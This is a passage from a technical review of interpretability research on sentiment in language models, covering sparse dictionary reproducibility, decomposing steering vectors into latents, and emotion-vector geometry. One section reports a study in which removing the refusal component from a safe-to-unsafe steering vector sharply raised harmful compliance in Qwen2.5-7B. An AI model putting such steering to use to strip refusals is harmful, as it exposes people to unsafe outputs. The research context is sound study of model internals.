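A random seed sets the values from which a dictionary's training starts. If the latents were the model's own features, the seed shouldn't matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in the seed. They matched each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other, and counted the two as shared if both their encoder vectors and their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

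Separate training runs of a sparse dictionary shared only 42% of about 32,000 latents for a feedforward network in Pythia-160M, and 30% of 131,000 for one in Llama 3 8B. Among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared latents had convincing descriptions, so a plausible label on a praise latent doesn't mean that another training run would find the same latent.

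Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents, as did dictionaries with more active latents per token. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the mismatch because absorption gets worse when fewer latents are active, yet dictionaries with fewer active latents overlapped more.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a less discouraging picture. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2's residual stream, and a latent reappeared in 75% of the other runs on average. They compared only decoder vectors and allowed several latents to match the same one, but a stricter one-to-one matching gave nearly the same result. The type of dictionary made a large difference, as these figures for GPT-2 show:

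| Dictionary | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of other runs | Latents found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The L1 dictionary was the most reproducible but reconstructed the activations least accurately, so reproducibility alone is a poor reason to trust one dictionary's count of sentiment features over another's.

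Gerasimov and colleagues called the latents that recurred stable, and found that removing them from the reconstruction worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. A latent for praise in general may therefore be more likely to recur than one for a fragment of "fantastic", though nobody in these studies checked sentiment separately.

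Even the unstable latents may reflect something real. In an artificial example, Gerasimov and colleagues gave 80 features their own directions and put another 20 in a single plane. Nearly every run recovered the 80, but a latent for one of the 20 had only about a one in four chance of reappearing in another run. The runs found roughly the same plane but divided it differently. If sentiment occupies a plane, with intensity along one axis and favourability along the other, latents for delight, contentment and outrage could change from run to run in the same way. That instability would then be a sign that sentiment has more than one dimension.

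The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than that from the artificial example. GPT-2's unstable latents spanned an effective 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, far more than the two dimensions of a plane. Two random subspaces that large would also overlap a lot.

Curved representations create a similar problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* found that Llama-3.1-8B arranges concepts such as age and temperature along curves. A few latents can span the space containing such a curve, or many latents can each cover a short stretch of it, with several equally good ways to divide it. In practice, dictionaries mixed the two solutions. One latent could represent all degrees of praise if sentiment followed a straight line, with larger values for stronger praise. But if sentiment follows a bent line, as Lyngbaek and colleagues found in sentence embeddings, a dictionary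 might have separate latents for mild and strong praise without the model having two features.

### The training text

More training text makes dictionaries more consistent, but only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that a dictionary can work well without being reproducible.

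The subject of the dictionary's training text should also affect the count. In the film example, the combined latent saves 30 activations per 100 texts because 30 of them praise a film. If only one did, the latent would save one activation, and training would probably use it for something else. For the same model, a dictionary trained on hotel reviews could therefore have a latent for praise of hotels where one trained on film reviews has a latent for praise of films.

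This is a prediction from the training objective, and the seed experiments can't test it because they all use the same text. A direct test would train dictionaries for one model on reviews of different subjects, then compare their latents for praise.

### General and specific latents together

The number of features can change with the dictionary and still reflect something in the model. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) checked whether the most active latent changed with a word's meaning. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In some pairs the word has two meanings, such as "space" for the universe and for a gap between teeth. Larger dictionaries for GPT-2 small generally did better, until the improvement levelled off. The labels for the meanings came from an existing dataset,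 so the added latents tracked distinctions that people make independently of any sparse dictionary.

Some splits in sentiment could be real in the same way, such as the one Shu and colleagues saw between disgust at food and disgust at cruelty. A model might represent both disapproval in general and several specific kinds of disapproval, in which case "one" and "many" would both be right at different levels of generality.

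Standard dictionaries show this poorly because the penalty discourages general and specific latents from being active together. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) changes the training to avoid this. Its dictionary for Gemma-2-2B has 65,536 latents in nested groups. Training minimizes the sum of the errors from rebuilding the activation with only the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary.

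Suppose the praise and film latents are in the first group and a "praise of films" latent is in a later one. The first group has to reconstruct film praise without the later latent, so the praise latent still has to activate on praise of films. The combined latent then improves the reconstruction only if the model represents something specific about praising films.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the design on the first-letter task with an average of 40 active latents per token. The absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a variant of TopK. The nested dictionary needed one latent per letter on average, while the TopK variant needed three. Its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and it took about 50% longer to train.

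They also tested 35 classification tasks on five subjects, including sentiment. Nested dictionaries consistently beat the standard TopK variant when a classifier could use only a few latents. But the published score averages all the tasks, so it doesn't show whether sentiment needed fewer latents.

Later designs build in the hierarchy more directly. *Tree SAE* (2026) links each specific latent to a general one and matches or beats earlier dictionaries on absorption and splitting. But neither kind of design guarantees a unique answer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training doesn't ensure the same useful latents recur across runs.

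A general praise latent in a nested dictionary would also not be strong evidence that the model uses a general praise feature, because the dictionary's design makes such a latent likely either way. The first group has few latents and must reconstruct the whole activation as well as it can. If the model had only separate features for approval of films, food and parties, the first group might still learn their average.

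The decoder vectors can't settle the matter either. Suppose three latents for praise of films, food and parties each combine equal parts of a shared praise direction and a direction for the subject, with all four directions perpendicular:

(p + f)/√2, (p + g)/√2 and (p + h)/√2

Any two of these vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Three separate but related approval features could have the same vectors. If the film part f also appears in the activations for neutral texts about films, it probably just represents the subject, which the dictionary has combined with a general praise feature. If it appears only when someone likes a film, the case for a separate film-approval feature is stronger.

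Any count also needs a stated level of detail. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that a dictionary with too few latents must omit or merge concepts, while one with too many must leave latents unused or represent the same concept twice. But judging whether there are too few or too many requires a complete list of the model's concepts, which nobody has. They evaluated hundreds of dictionaries and found that the latents responsible for most of the activity were systematically harder to interpret and more redundant. A count that gives every latent equal weight could be dominated by rarely active, easily interpreted latents for particular kinds of praise, and miss the few that account for most of the activity.

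## Writing the sentiment direction as a sum of dictionary latents

A fitted direction and a sparse dictionary describe the same activations, so we can use any dictionary to write the difference in means as a weighted sum of decoder vectors plus a remainder. The weights show which latents make up that sentiment direction, but they depend on the choice of dictionary as much as the counts in the previous section do.

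### Where the weights come from

For an activation a, a dictionary returns latent values z_i and the reconstruction Σ z_i d_i + b. If e is the reconstruction error, then by definition

a = Σ z_i d_i + b + e

Averaging this over the positive examples, doing the same for the negative ones and subtracting gives the difference in means, v. The constant b appears in both averages and cancels:

v = Σ w_i d_i + Δe

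w_i = (mean z_i on positive text) − (mean z_i on negative text)

Δe is the average error on positive text minus the average error on negative text. A latent's value is never negative, but its weight can be. For example, a latent that activates on complaints is more active on negative text, so its weight is negative. Negative weights allow a dictionary of one-sided latents to describe a two-sided direction.

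The equation holds for every dictionary, even one with random decoder vectors, because e includes whatever the latents do not capture. So decomposing a sentiment direction into forty latents is not evidence that the direction has forty parts.

Each weight also combines how often a latent is active with how strongly. For example, a dictionary might have 30 perpendicular latents for different kinds of praise. Each positive review activates three of them at a value of 2, negative reviews activate none, and all 30 are active equally often. Every latent then has a weight of 0.2. The direction is spread over all 30 latents although each positive review activates only three, so only 10% of the squared length of a review's praise lies along it. This may be one reason why the sentiment direction in Du and colleagues' study of tone accounted for so little of the difference within individual pairs of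 texts.

### Film reviews and restaurant reviews

The next example uses four latents with perpendicular decoder vectors of length 1. The invented values are averages over each group of reviews.

| Latent | Positive film reviews | Negative film reviews | Weight for films | Weight for restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| praise | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| praise of films | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| complaint | 0.1 | 1.6 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
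| praise of food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With no reconstruction error, the film direction is (2, 1, −1.5, 0) and the restaurant direction is (2, 0, −1.5, 1). Both have squared length 7.25, and their dot product is 2 × 2 + 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.25. Their cosine similarity is

6.25 / 7.25 ≈ 0.86

Each of the two directions is a sum of three latents, and the directions share only two of them. Someone who saw only the directions could easily mistake them for noisy estimates of one sentiment feature.

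Even a cosine similarity of 1 between the two directions wouldn't show that sentiment is a single feature. Without the two specific latents, both directions would be 2 × praise − 1.5 × complaint, which still combines two latents. Two corpora give the same direction whenever they combine the same latents in the same proportions, so a sentiment direction that transfers between corpora could be one feature or several.

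High cosines can mislead in real models too. *TOPol* searched Gemma 3 4B's activations on Amazon reviews for directions that split the reviews of a topic into two groups, and found 543 that reappeared when it repeated the search on separate halves of the data. Compared at layer 16, these directions looked nearly parallel, with one direction accounting for 91.9% of their variance. But the words that distinguished the two ends of each direction varied widely, and the groups formed by vocabulary matched those formed by angle no better than chance.

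In the same study, one axis among reviews of how-to and reference books ran from "waste money" to words like "excellent" and "comprehensive", yet its cosine similarity with the sentiment direction (the difference in means between high and low ratings) was only 0.03. The model may represent usefulness as a reference book separately from general sentiment. However, this axis separates the reviews best at layer 4, whereas the sentiment direction comes from layer 16, so the difference in layers may explain some of the low similarity.

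### One feature written as two latents

The weights can also make one feature look like several. Take the previous section's combined latent for praise of films, with decoder vector (p + f)/√2, where p is the model's praise direction and f its film direction. Let positive film reviews have the activation p + f, and let negative ones, for simplicity, have only f. The combined latent has a value of √2 on the positive reviews, and the film latent has a value of 1 on the negative ones. The difference in means is then

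√2 × (p + f)/√2 − f = p

The model has one praise feature, but it is written in the dictionary as two latents whose weights have opposite signs. The film latent's weight of −1 cancels the film part of the combined latent. It does not mean that positive reviews have less to do with films. If a researcher dropped the film latent as irrelevant, the remaining vector would be p + f, which includes film as well as praise.

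### Running the direction through the encoder

Feeding the sentiment direction to the encoder as if it were an activation, to see which latents activate, can miss latents with negative coefficients. In the invented restaurant dictionary from the first section, the difference in means was (1.5, −2, 0). Given this vector, the encoder outputs 1.3 for praise of food and zero for everything else. Complaints about service, the larger part of the direction, come to −2.2 before ReLU and zero after it.

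Reversing the direction causes a different error. For (−1.5, 2, 0), the encoder activates the latent for complaints about service at 1.8, but also the grief latent at 0.7 and the boredom latent at 2.2. For the average negative activation, it gives 0 for grief and only 0.3 for boredom. The boredom latent's decoder vector points largely away from praise of food, so subtracting that praise activates the latent.

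Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, documented both errors in Gemma-2-2B. Their main case was corrigibility, here the model's willingness to accept changes to its own behaviour. They took pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differed only in the final answer, averaged the differences between their activations at layer 14, and encoded the result with a dictionary of 16,384 latents. For comparison, they also encoded a vector of zeros. These are the five most active latents for each:

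| Latent | Corrigibility vector | Vector of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |
| 15471 | not in top five | 11.84 |

For a vector of zeros, the encoder's offsets alone determine which latents activate. The corrigibility vector is much shorter than an ordinary activation, so the same offsets largely determine which latents activate for it too.

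Lengthening the vector doesn't solve this. Ordinary activations share some components whatever the text is about. These shared components are strongly negative in the direction of latent 4888, for example, and the encoder adds an offset of 86.2 to compensate, which keeps the latent near zero on most text. Subtracting one average activation from another removes the shared components, but the encoder still adds the 86.2.

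The encoder's inability to return negative values causes a separate problem. Of the latents that were active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts. These latents need negative weights, but the encoder can only return zero for them. Some of them also cause false positives. For example, latent 14004 was active on the negative prompts, while latent 3517 was rarely active on either kind. Because the two have a cosine similarity of −0.82, the encoder gave latent 3517 a positive weight in the corrigibility vector, although a negative weight on latent 14004 would be a more natural reading.

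Mayne and colleagues repeated the analysis for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. The top two latents were the same every time, and 44 to 58 of the 100 largest differences in latent values were negative. Sentiment was not one of the seven, but both problems come from subtracting averages and then forbidding negative values, so they should affect a sentiment direction too.

For future work, Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding the positive and negative activations before subtracting. This gives the weights w_i derived above, but it requires two reconstructions for every difference, so the result can contain errors from both.

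### Steering with part of a vector

Researchers can split a vector into latents and test which ones change the model's output. In 2024, Conmy and Nanda at Google DeepMind reported two such tests in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, using GPT-2 XL and a dictionary of 131,072 latents.

Conmy and Nanda began with an existing anger vector, the activations for "Anger" minus those for "Calm" at layer 20. On the last token of "Anger", one latent supplied 16% of the summed latent values, and the text that activated it most strongly was clearly about anger. They added this latent's decoder vector while the model continued the prompt "I think you're". They counted the continuations that contained words from an anger list, and measured how much adding the vector worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text. The single latent gave a better trade-off between these two effects than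 the whole anger vector did.

Much of the vector was therefore unnecessary for producing angry text. "Anger" and "Calm" differ in spelling and in how they split into tokens, and a vector made from one pair of words includes those differences. The test is fairly crude, though, because the list counted "idiot" as anger and the most effective setting used just over 30 times the latent's usual value. The experiment also can't show whether anger is one feature, because other latents might have worked too.

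Conmy and Nanda got less tidy results with a second vector, for weddings, which they computed by subtracting the activations for "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those for "I talk about weddings constantly". The dictionary returned many interpretable latents, including two for the word "wedding" and others for plurals, words ending in "-ly" and what follows "talking about". When they kept only the latents that made sense to them, the resulting vector steered much worse than the original.

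Subtracting the three or five strongest latents that were active only on the negative prompt recovered some of the missing effect and improved the steering drastically. Conmy and Nanda weren't sure why. One possible explanation is cancellation, as in the film example. The subtracted latents may remove any unwanted content that the latents from the positive prompt bring with them.

They improved the original vector by removing two directions for blank spaces, which were an artefact of padding one prompt to the length of the other. Choosing the meaningful latents by hand did not improve it.

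### Sentiment vectors with adjusted weights

He, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-SSV*, built a vector for sentiment itself. They took 10,000 film reviews written by GPT-4o-mini and selected the latents that best separated positive from negative ones. They started from the difference in average latent values, then trained the weights to move negative reviews towards the positive average while keeping the model's text fluent. These are the five largest weights in each of two models, with shortened versions of the automatic descriptions:

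| Llama-3.1-8B | Weight | Gemma-2-9B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative sentiment towards film characters | −6.76 | criticism of content or performances | −12.00 |
| criticism of performance or quality | −3.24 | actions and events in a narrative | 9.43 |
| achievements in entertainment | 2.79 | film quality and storytelling | −8.48 |
| punctuation and structural symbols | 2.32 | enjoyment and recommendation of books | 8.32 |
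| professional achievements and recognition | 1.99 | costs and transparency | −6.45 |

In both models, the weight with the largest magnitude is negative and falls on a latent for criticism. Latents for general praise are harder to find. Those with positive weights represent achievements, events in a story and praise of books, though every training review was about a film. Each sentiment vector therefore appears to combine several features, some of them about reviewing.

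The negative weight on Gemma's film-quality latent looks strange in a vector meant to make film reviews favourable. The latent could be cancelling what another latent adds, like the film latent in the example above. Training could also have given it a negative weight because that happened to help, or the latent's description could be wrong.

Because these weights were trained, they are poor evidence about the difference in means. In Llama, the starting vector produced positive text 13.7% of the time, compared with 12.3% without steering and 63.2% with the trained vector. But He and colleagues scale the starting vector to length 1, while the ten largest trained weights alone have a combined length of about 9.3, so a difference in strength could explain much of the gap. An ordinary difference in means reached 45.6% in the same model, so class averages can supply a useful direction.

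Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, kept the difference in means but changed the activations that go into it. They ranked the latents by how far apart their averages were on positive and negative examples, relative to their variance within each group. They multiplied the values of the top k latents by a factor m, decoded the result, added the original reconstruction error back and recalculated the difference in means. By the identity above, the new vector is

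v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ w_i d_i

where the sum covers only the top k latents. The method removes nothing, but makes the other latents and the error a smaller share of the total.

Suppose we choose the praise and complaint latents for the film and restaurant directions and set m = 10. The directions become (20, 1, −15, 0) and (20, 0, −15, 1), and their cosine similarity rises from 0.86 to 0.998. They now look like a single sentiment direction only because the method amplified what they already shared, so agreement between cleaned directions is weak evidence about how many features the model has.

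Zhao and colleagues tested the method in Llama-3.1-8B on six concepts, two of which involve sentiment. They measured the increase in the share of outputs that went in the intended direction. For difference in means, cleaning raised that increase from 38% to 44% on Amazon reviews and from −2% to 2% on Twitter sentiment. With 50 prompts per concept, these gains amount to three and two prompts. They also searched over 35 combinations of k and m, so some of the improvement could come from having more settings to choose from.

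Zhao and colleagues also tried amplifying the latents outside the top k. This usually made steering worse, as expected if those latents are mostly noise, but in some cases it made little difference. They suggest that information about a concept may be spread over many latents, including some outside the top k.

### The part the dictionary misses

The error term Δe could also contain sentiment, in addition to the weighted sum. Averaging over enough text cancels errors unrelated to sentiment but leaves those that vary systematically with it. These can be a large part of the direction even when they are a tiny part of each activation.

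For example, suppose a typical activation has a squared length of 100 and the difference in means has a squared length of 8, of which Δe contributes 2. If the systematic part of the error is equal and opposite in the two groups, it has a squared length of only 0.5 in each. A dictionary could then reconstruct 99.5% of an activation's squared length and still miss a quarter of the sentiment direction's squared length.

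Some of Δe may belong to latents already in the sum, because an L1 penalty makes their values too low. If a praise latent should have a value of 2 on positive text but has a value of 1.8, the missing 0.2 goes into the error and the latent's weight in the sum is too low.

The rest could be something the dictionary has no latent for. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part it can't. New dictionaries trained on the second part had larger errors and less interpretable latents, so the first part is more likely to contain ordinary features that the original dictionary had no room for.

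A dictionary trained on a narrower range of text may leave less unexplained. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B on clinical text and compared them with Google's public Gemma Scope dictionaries, which were trained on general text. On clinical text, the clinical dictionaries had smaller reconstruction errors, and those errors contained less linear structure. A dictionary trained on reviews might likewise account for more of a sentiment direction.

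Conmy and Nanda's experiment with the wedding vector comes closest to directly testing how much the error matters. They reconstructed both prompts, subtracted one reconstruction from the other and steered with the difference, which leaves out Δe. The difference worked notably worse than the original vector at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high ones. So the latents contained most, but not all, of what made the original vector work. For sentiment, a researcher could steer with Σ w_i d_i and Δe separately and compare the effects.

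### Newer decompositions

One way to avoid the encoder problem is to train a dictionary on differences between activations rather than on the activations themselves. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) paired each token's activation in positive text with the most similar activation in negative text and took the difference. They trained a dictionary of 16 latents on these differences, with about four active at a time and no constant in the decoder. Each difference is therefore roughly a sum of a few decoder vectors with positive weights.

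In one experiment, the positive texts were answers to medical research questions and the negative texts were general instructions and answers. At layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, the difference in means split into four directions: cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings, and disease. Hiramatsu and colleagues steered the model with each direction and had another model name the main concept in each response. The names had an average similarity of 0.33 for the four directions and 0.21 for the difference in means, so the narrower directions had more consistent effects.

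Medical text likely differs from general text in more than one way, so this is an easy case. The count of four directions also depends heavily on the procedure, in which language models acting as judges discarded directions that were irrelevant or overlapped with others. Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the same filter to randomly chosen differences and found that it explained part of the gain in consistency. A standard matrix factorisation of the same differences gave three directions at that layer.

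Their second experiment suggests that the parts of a difference in means can have opposing effects. A vector from safe to unsafe responses contained a component for refusing requests. In Qwen2.5-7B at layer 13, the original vector raised a score for harmful compliance from 0.018 to 0.057, while the vector without its refusal component raised it to 0.352. The effect of removing the component was much smaller at the other layers tested, and absent at one of them. A sentiment direction could contain similar opposing parts, for example if the positive reviews in a dataset were also more restrained than the negative ones.

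*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) builds emotion vectors from existing latents. Of the 16,384 latents in one dictionary, 310 were strongly active on emotional text and nearly inactive on neutral text. Vectors made from the distinctive latents of awe, grief, fear and rage had cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 with one another. If two vectors have the same length and differ only in perpendicular parts, as the film and restaurant directions do, a cosine of 0.95 means they share 95% of their squared length. Awe and rage are different sentiments, so most of what these vectors share is probably emotional intensity.

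*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the sentiment direction into emotions rather than latents. Khan and colleagues used Reddit comments labelled with eight emotions to fit eight directions in two small Qwen2.5 models. Each direction is the average activation for one emotion minus the average for the other seven. The directions sum to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions. Khan and colleagues calculated how much of a sentiment direction's squared length lies in that space. They also averaged the directions for the four pleasant emotions, subtracted the average for the four unpleasant ones, and compared the result with the sentiment direction.

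| Model and text | Share of sentiment direction in emotion space | Cosine with pleasant minus unpleasant | Same cosine after removing the neutral component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, film reviews | 49.5% | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| 3B, film reviews | 40.9% | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| 0.5B, tweets | 59.4% | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 3B, tweets | 57.4% | 0.17 | 0.66 |

The emotion directions account for 41% to 59% of the sentiment direction, compared with about 1% or less for random seven-dimensional spaces, so the overlap is substantial. The best mixture of the emotion directions therefore has a cosine similarity of about 0.64 to 0.77 with sentiment. The rest of the sentiment direction might represent evaluation without much emotion, as in "poorly edited", or something specific to films or tweets.

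The last column shows that a low cosine can be misleading. A single component accounted for over 99% of the variation among neutral texts, and removing it from the emotion directions raised the cosine for tweets in the smaller model from 0.08 to 0.72. The raw cosines made pleasantness and sentiment look almost unrelated in these models because this large component, which had little connection to either, obscured their similarity.

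Khan and colleagues also removed the whole emotion space while the models classified text. On tweets, accuracy fell from about 87% to 78% in both models, whereas removing random spaces lowered it by less than a point. On film reviews, it fell by 1.5 points in the smaller model and 4.2 in the larger. Because the emotion space takes up more of the activation than a random one, they also compared removals that changed the activation by the same amount. Removing the emotion space then lowered accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing a random space on tweets, and by about 0.6 points more on film reviews, which could be chance. The models could still classify most texts correctly without the part of the sentiment direction that these emotions account for.

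## Sentiment as one axis among the emotions

Khan and colleagues could express about half of a sentiment direction in terms of eight emotions. This suggests a third description of sentiment, besides the single direction and the sparse dictionary. The model would represent emotions in a space with a few main dimensions, and sentiment would be the one along which emotions vary most. Joy and gratitude would lie near one end of it, and fear and grief near the other. Other dimensions would separate joy from gratitude and fear from grief.

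Researchers map this space with emotion vectors, which are quite unlike dictionary latents. They choose a list of emotion words and make one vector from labelled text for each word, so their choice of list determines the number of vectors. Emotion vectors are dense, meaning that every text has a positive or negative score on all of them, whereas most latents are inactive on most text. Emotion vectors also overlap. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found that the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" in Gemma-2-27B had a cosine similarity of 0.987, so they are almost the same vector.

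### Good and bad in the meanings of words

Psychologists found a similar space in people's judgements in the 1950s. Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales such as soft to hard and ugly to beautiful, a method they called the semantic differential. Three dimensions captured most of the ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

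Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same dimensions in Gemma 3's embedding matrix, the table that holds each token's vector before the first layer. They made a direction for each of 28 scales by averaging the vector differences within ten pairs of antonyms, then scored 301 words on every scale. The scores correlated at 0.3 to 0.7 with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people.

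Three principal components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variance in the scores. If the scales had been unrelated, any three components would have accounted for about 11%. Evaluation was the first component in all three sizes of Gemma. The second ran from words like "plain" to words like "spicy", which is closer to vibrancy than to potency. The third was roughly activity.

Kozlowski and colleagues also showed that the overlap between scales affects the model's answers. For example, moving the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" makes the model more likely to call winter kind. Across all pairs of scales, these side effects grew in proportion to the cosine similarity between the two directions. The side effects don't require a general evaluation feature, because adding one vector raises a word's score on every direction that overlaps with it. Beauty and kindness could be separate features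 that point in similar directions.

### 171 emotion vectors in Claude

The largest study of emotion vectors is Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions, which makes 205,200 stories. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for emotion e is

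v_e = m_e − m

where m_e is the average activation over the stories about e and m is the average over all the emotions. They also ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model, found the principal components that explained half of the variance in those activations, and removed these components from every emotion vector.

The first principal component of the 171 vectors accounts for 26% of their variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15% and separates serene and reflective emotions from angry and playful ones. (Some of the study's figures give 27% and 14%.) For 45 of the emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues could compare the components with human ratings from a 1970s study. The first component correlated with valence at 0.81, and the second correlated with arousal at 0.66.

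Valence is the largest component, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the variance among the emotion vectors. Because the vectors average to zero, this variance is their combined squared length. The first two components leave 59% of it unexplained, so the emotion vectors differ mostly in ways other than pleasantness and intensity.

Subtracting m also removes whatever all 171 emotions share, including any general difference between emotional and neutral text. This difference is much the same as the charge direction that Tigges and colleagues described. The resulting vectors show how emotions differ from one another but not where neutral text lies. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, included neutral text and found a V-shaped layout in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, with neutral at the point and positive and negative emotions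 along the two arms. This resembles the bent line that Lyngbaek and colleagues found in sentence embeddings.

### What comes from the words and the list

Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the geometry particularly surprising. They expect that a simple embedding model applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone, might give a similar result, and they treat the match with human ratings as a sanity check.

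Hollowell tested this while repeating the analysis on Gemma-2-27B, which had not been trained as an assistant. He had Claude write 205,200 new stories to the same design. He then built one set of emotion vectors from layer 31 of 46 and another from the embedding matrix alone, by averaging the word embeddings in each story.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma-2-27B, layer 31 | Gemma-2-27B, embeddings only |
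|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in first component | 26% | 26.7% | 23.1% |
| Correlation with valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Variance in second component | 15% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| Correlation with arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

The caution was justified, because a first component of nearly the same size exists before any layer has run. It already tracks valence moderately well because sad and happy stories use different words. The layers then bring it closer to human judgements of valence and produce most of its match with arousal.

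The share of variance the component explains is a poor indicator of what it represents. In Gemma, that share peaked at 43% at layer 10, but the component's correlation with valence averaged less than 0.5 across the first 22 layers. At layers 27 to 34, it explained only about 27% of the variance, but its correlation with valence averaged 0.74.

The choice of emotions also matters, especially for arousal. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions instead of 171, arousal no longer fell on the second component in two thirds of the sets. This probably explains why *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which used 27 emotions, found that one component of Llama-3.1-8B's emotion vectors captured valence (correlation up to 0.89) but no single component captured arousal (0.54 at best). In Hollowell's analysis, valence remained stable in smaller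 sets.

The first component doesn't always track valence. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, applied a similar method to two smaller models. The component's correlation with valence peaked at 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. But in the Gemma model, with stories written by Apertus, the correlation fell almost to zero by layer 18, although the overall arrangement of the emotions changed little. The vectors probably still carried information about valence, but it was no longer the main way they differed.

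The valence direction also changed from layer to layer. In Apertus-8B, on its own stories, no two layers had valence directions with an absolute cosine similarity above 0.49. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may be noise, since they used only nine stories per emotion. If it isn't, the model could have a valence axis at every layer that points in a different direction at each one.

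*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, in small models, subtracting the average over emotions did not give a space organised by valence at all, though steering with emotion vectors still changed what the models wrote. The study used 20 emotions with at most ten stories each, so the vectors may have been too noisy to show a valence axis.

### An axis from nine emotions

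The valence axis in Radwan's study is a small version of the same idea. It is the first principal component of nine average activations, one for each category: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, joy, inspiration, tenderness and neutral. Each average comes from about 50 short paragraphs.

In Llama-3-8B, a positive film-review sentence scored higher on this axis than a negative one 77.2% of the time, compared with 82.8% for a probe trained on 6,920 labelled sentences. An axis built from only five paragraphs per emotion scored 56.3%, and one built from the nine emotion words alone scored 50%, which is chance. The score was still rising between 30 and 50 paragraphs, so more text might have closed some of the gap. In the related study by Radwan and colleagues, a control with nonsense words also scored at chance.

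Labels enter the method in two places, although Radwan calls it label-free. He chose the layer by checking which one classified labelled film reviews best. The list of categories also has four pleasant emotions, four unpleasant ones and a neutral one, so a contrast between pleasant and unpleasant is built into the data.

However, a balanced list of emotions doesn't guarantee a valence axis. Radwan applied the same method to a model of electrical brain activity recorded while people watched emotional videos. Joy and fear were at the same end of the first component, with scores of 0.71 and 0.69. The component looked more like arousal and didn't separate pleasant videos from unpleasant ones. So valence comes first in language models partly because of the choice of emotions and partly because of something about text, or how models represent it.

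He also reports that one sentiment classifier, trained on text scores, works on images, sounds and brain recordings. This is weaker evidence of a shared axis than it seems, because he fitted a separate axis for each medium, using labels to fit the one for brain recordings. The classifier only adds a slope and a threshold, which cannot change the order of the scores, and his measure of success depends only on that order. This is why the result for images was 0.961 whether the classifier was trained on text, sound or brain recordings.

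### How much of sentiment lies in the emotion space

Khan and colleagues compared their eight emotion directions with a sentiment direction from the same two Qwen2.5 models. They call the share of the sentiment direction that lies in the emotion space its coverage:

coverage = ‖QQᵀd‖² / ‖d‖²

Here d is the sentiment direction and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the emotion space. Multiplying d by QQᵀ keeps the part of d inside that space and discards the rest. For example, if d = (2, 1, 2) and the emotion space is the plane of the first two coordinates, the part inside is (2, 1, 0) and the coverage is 5/9, or 56%.

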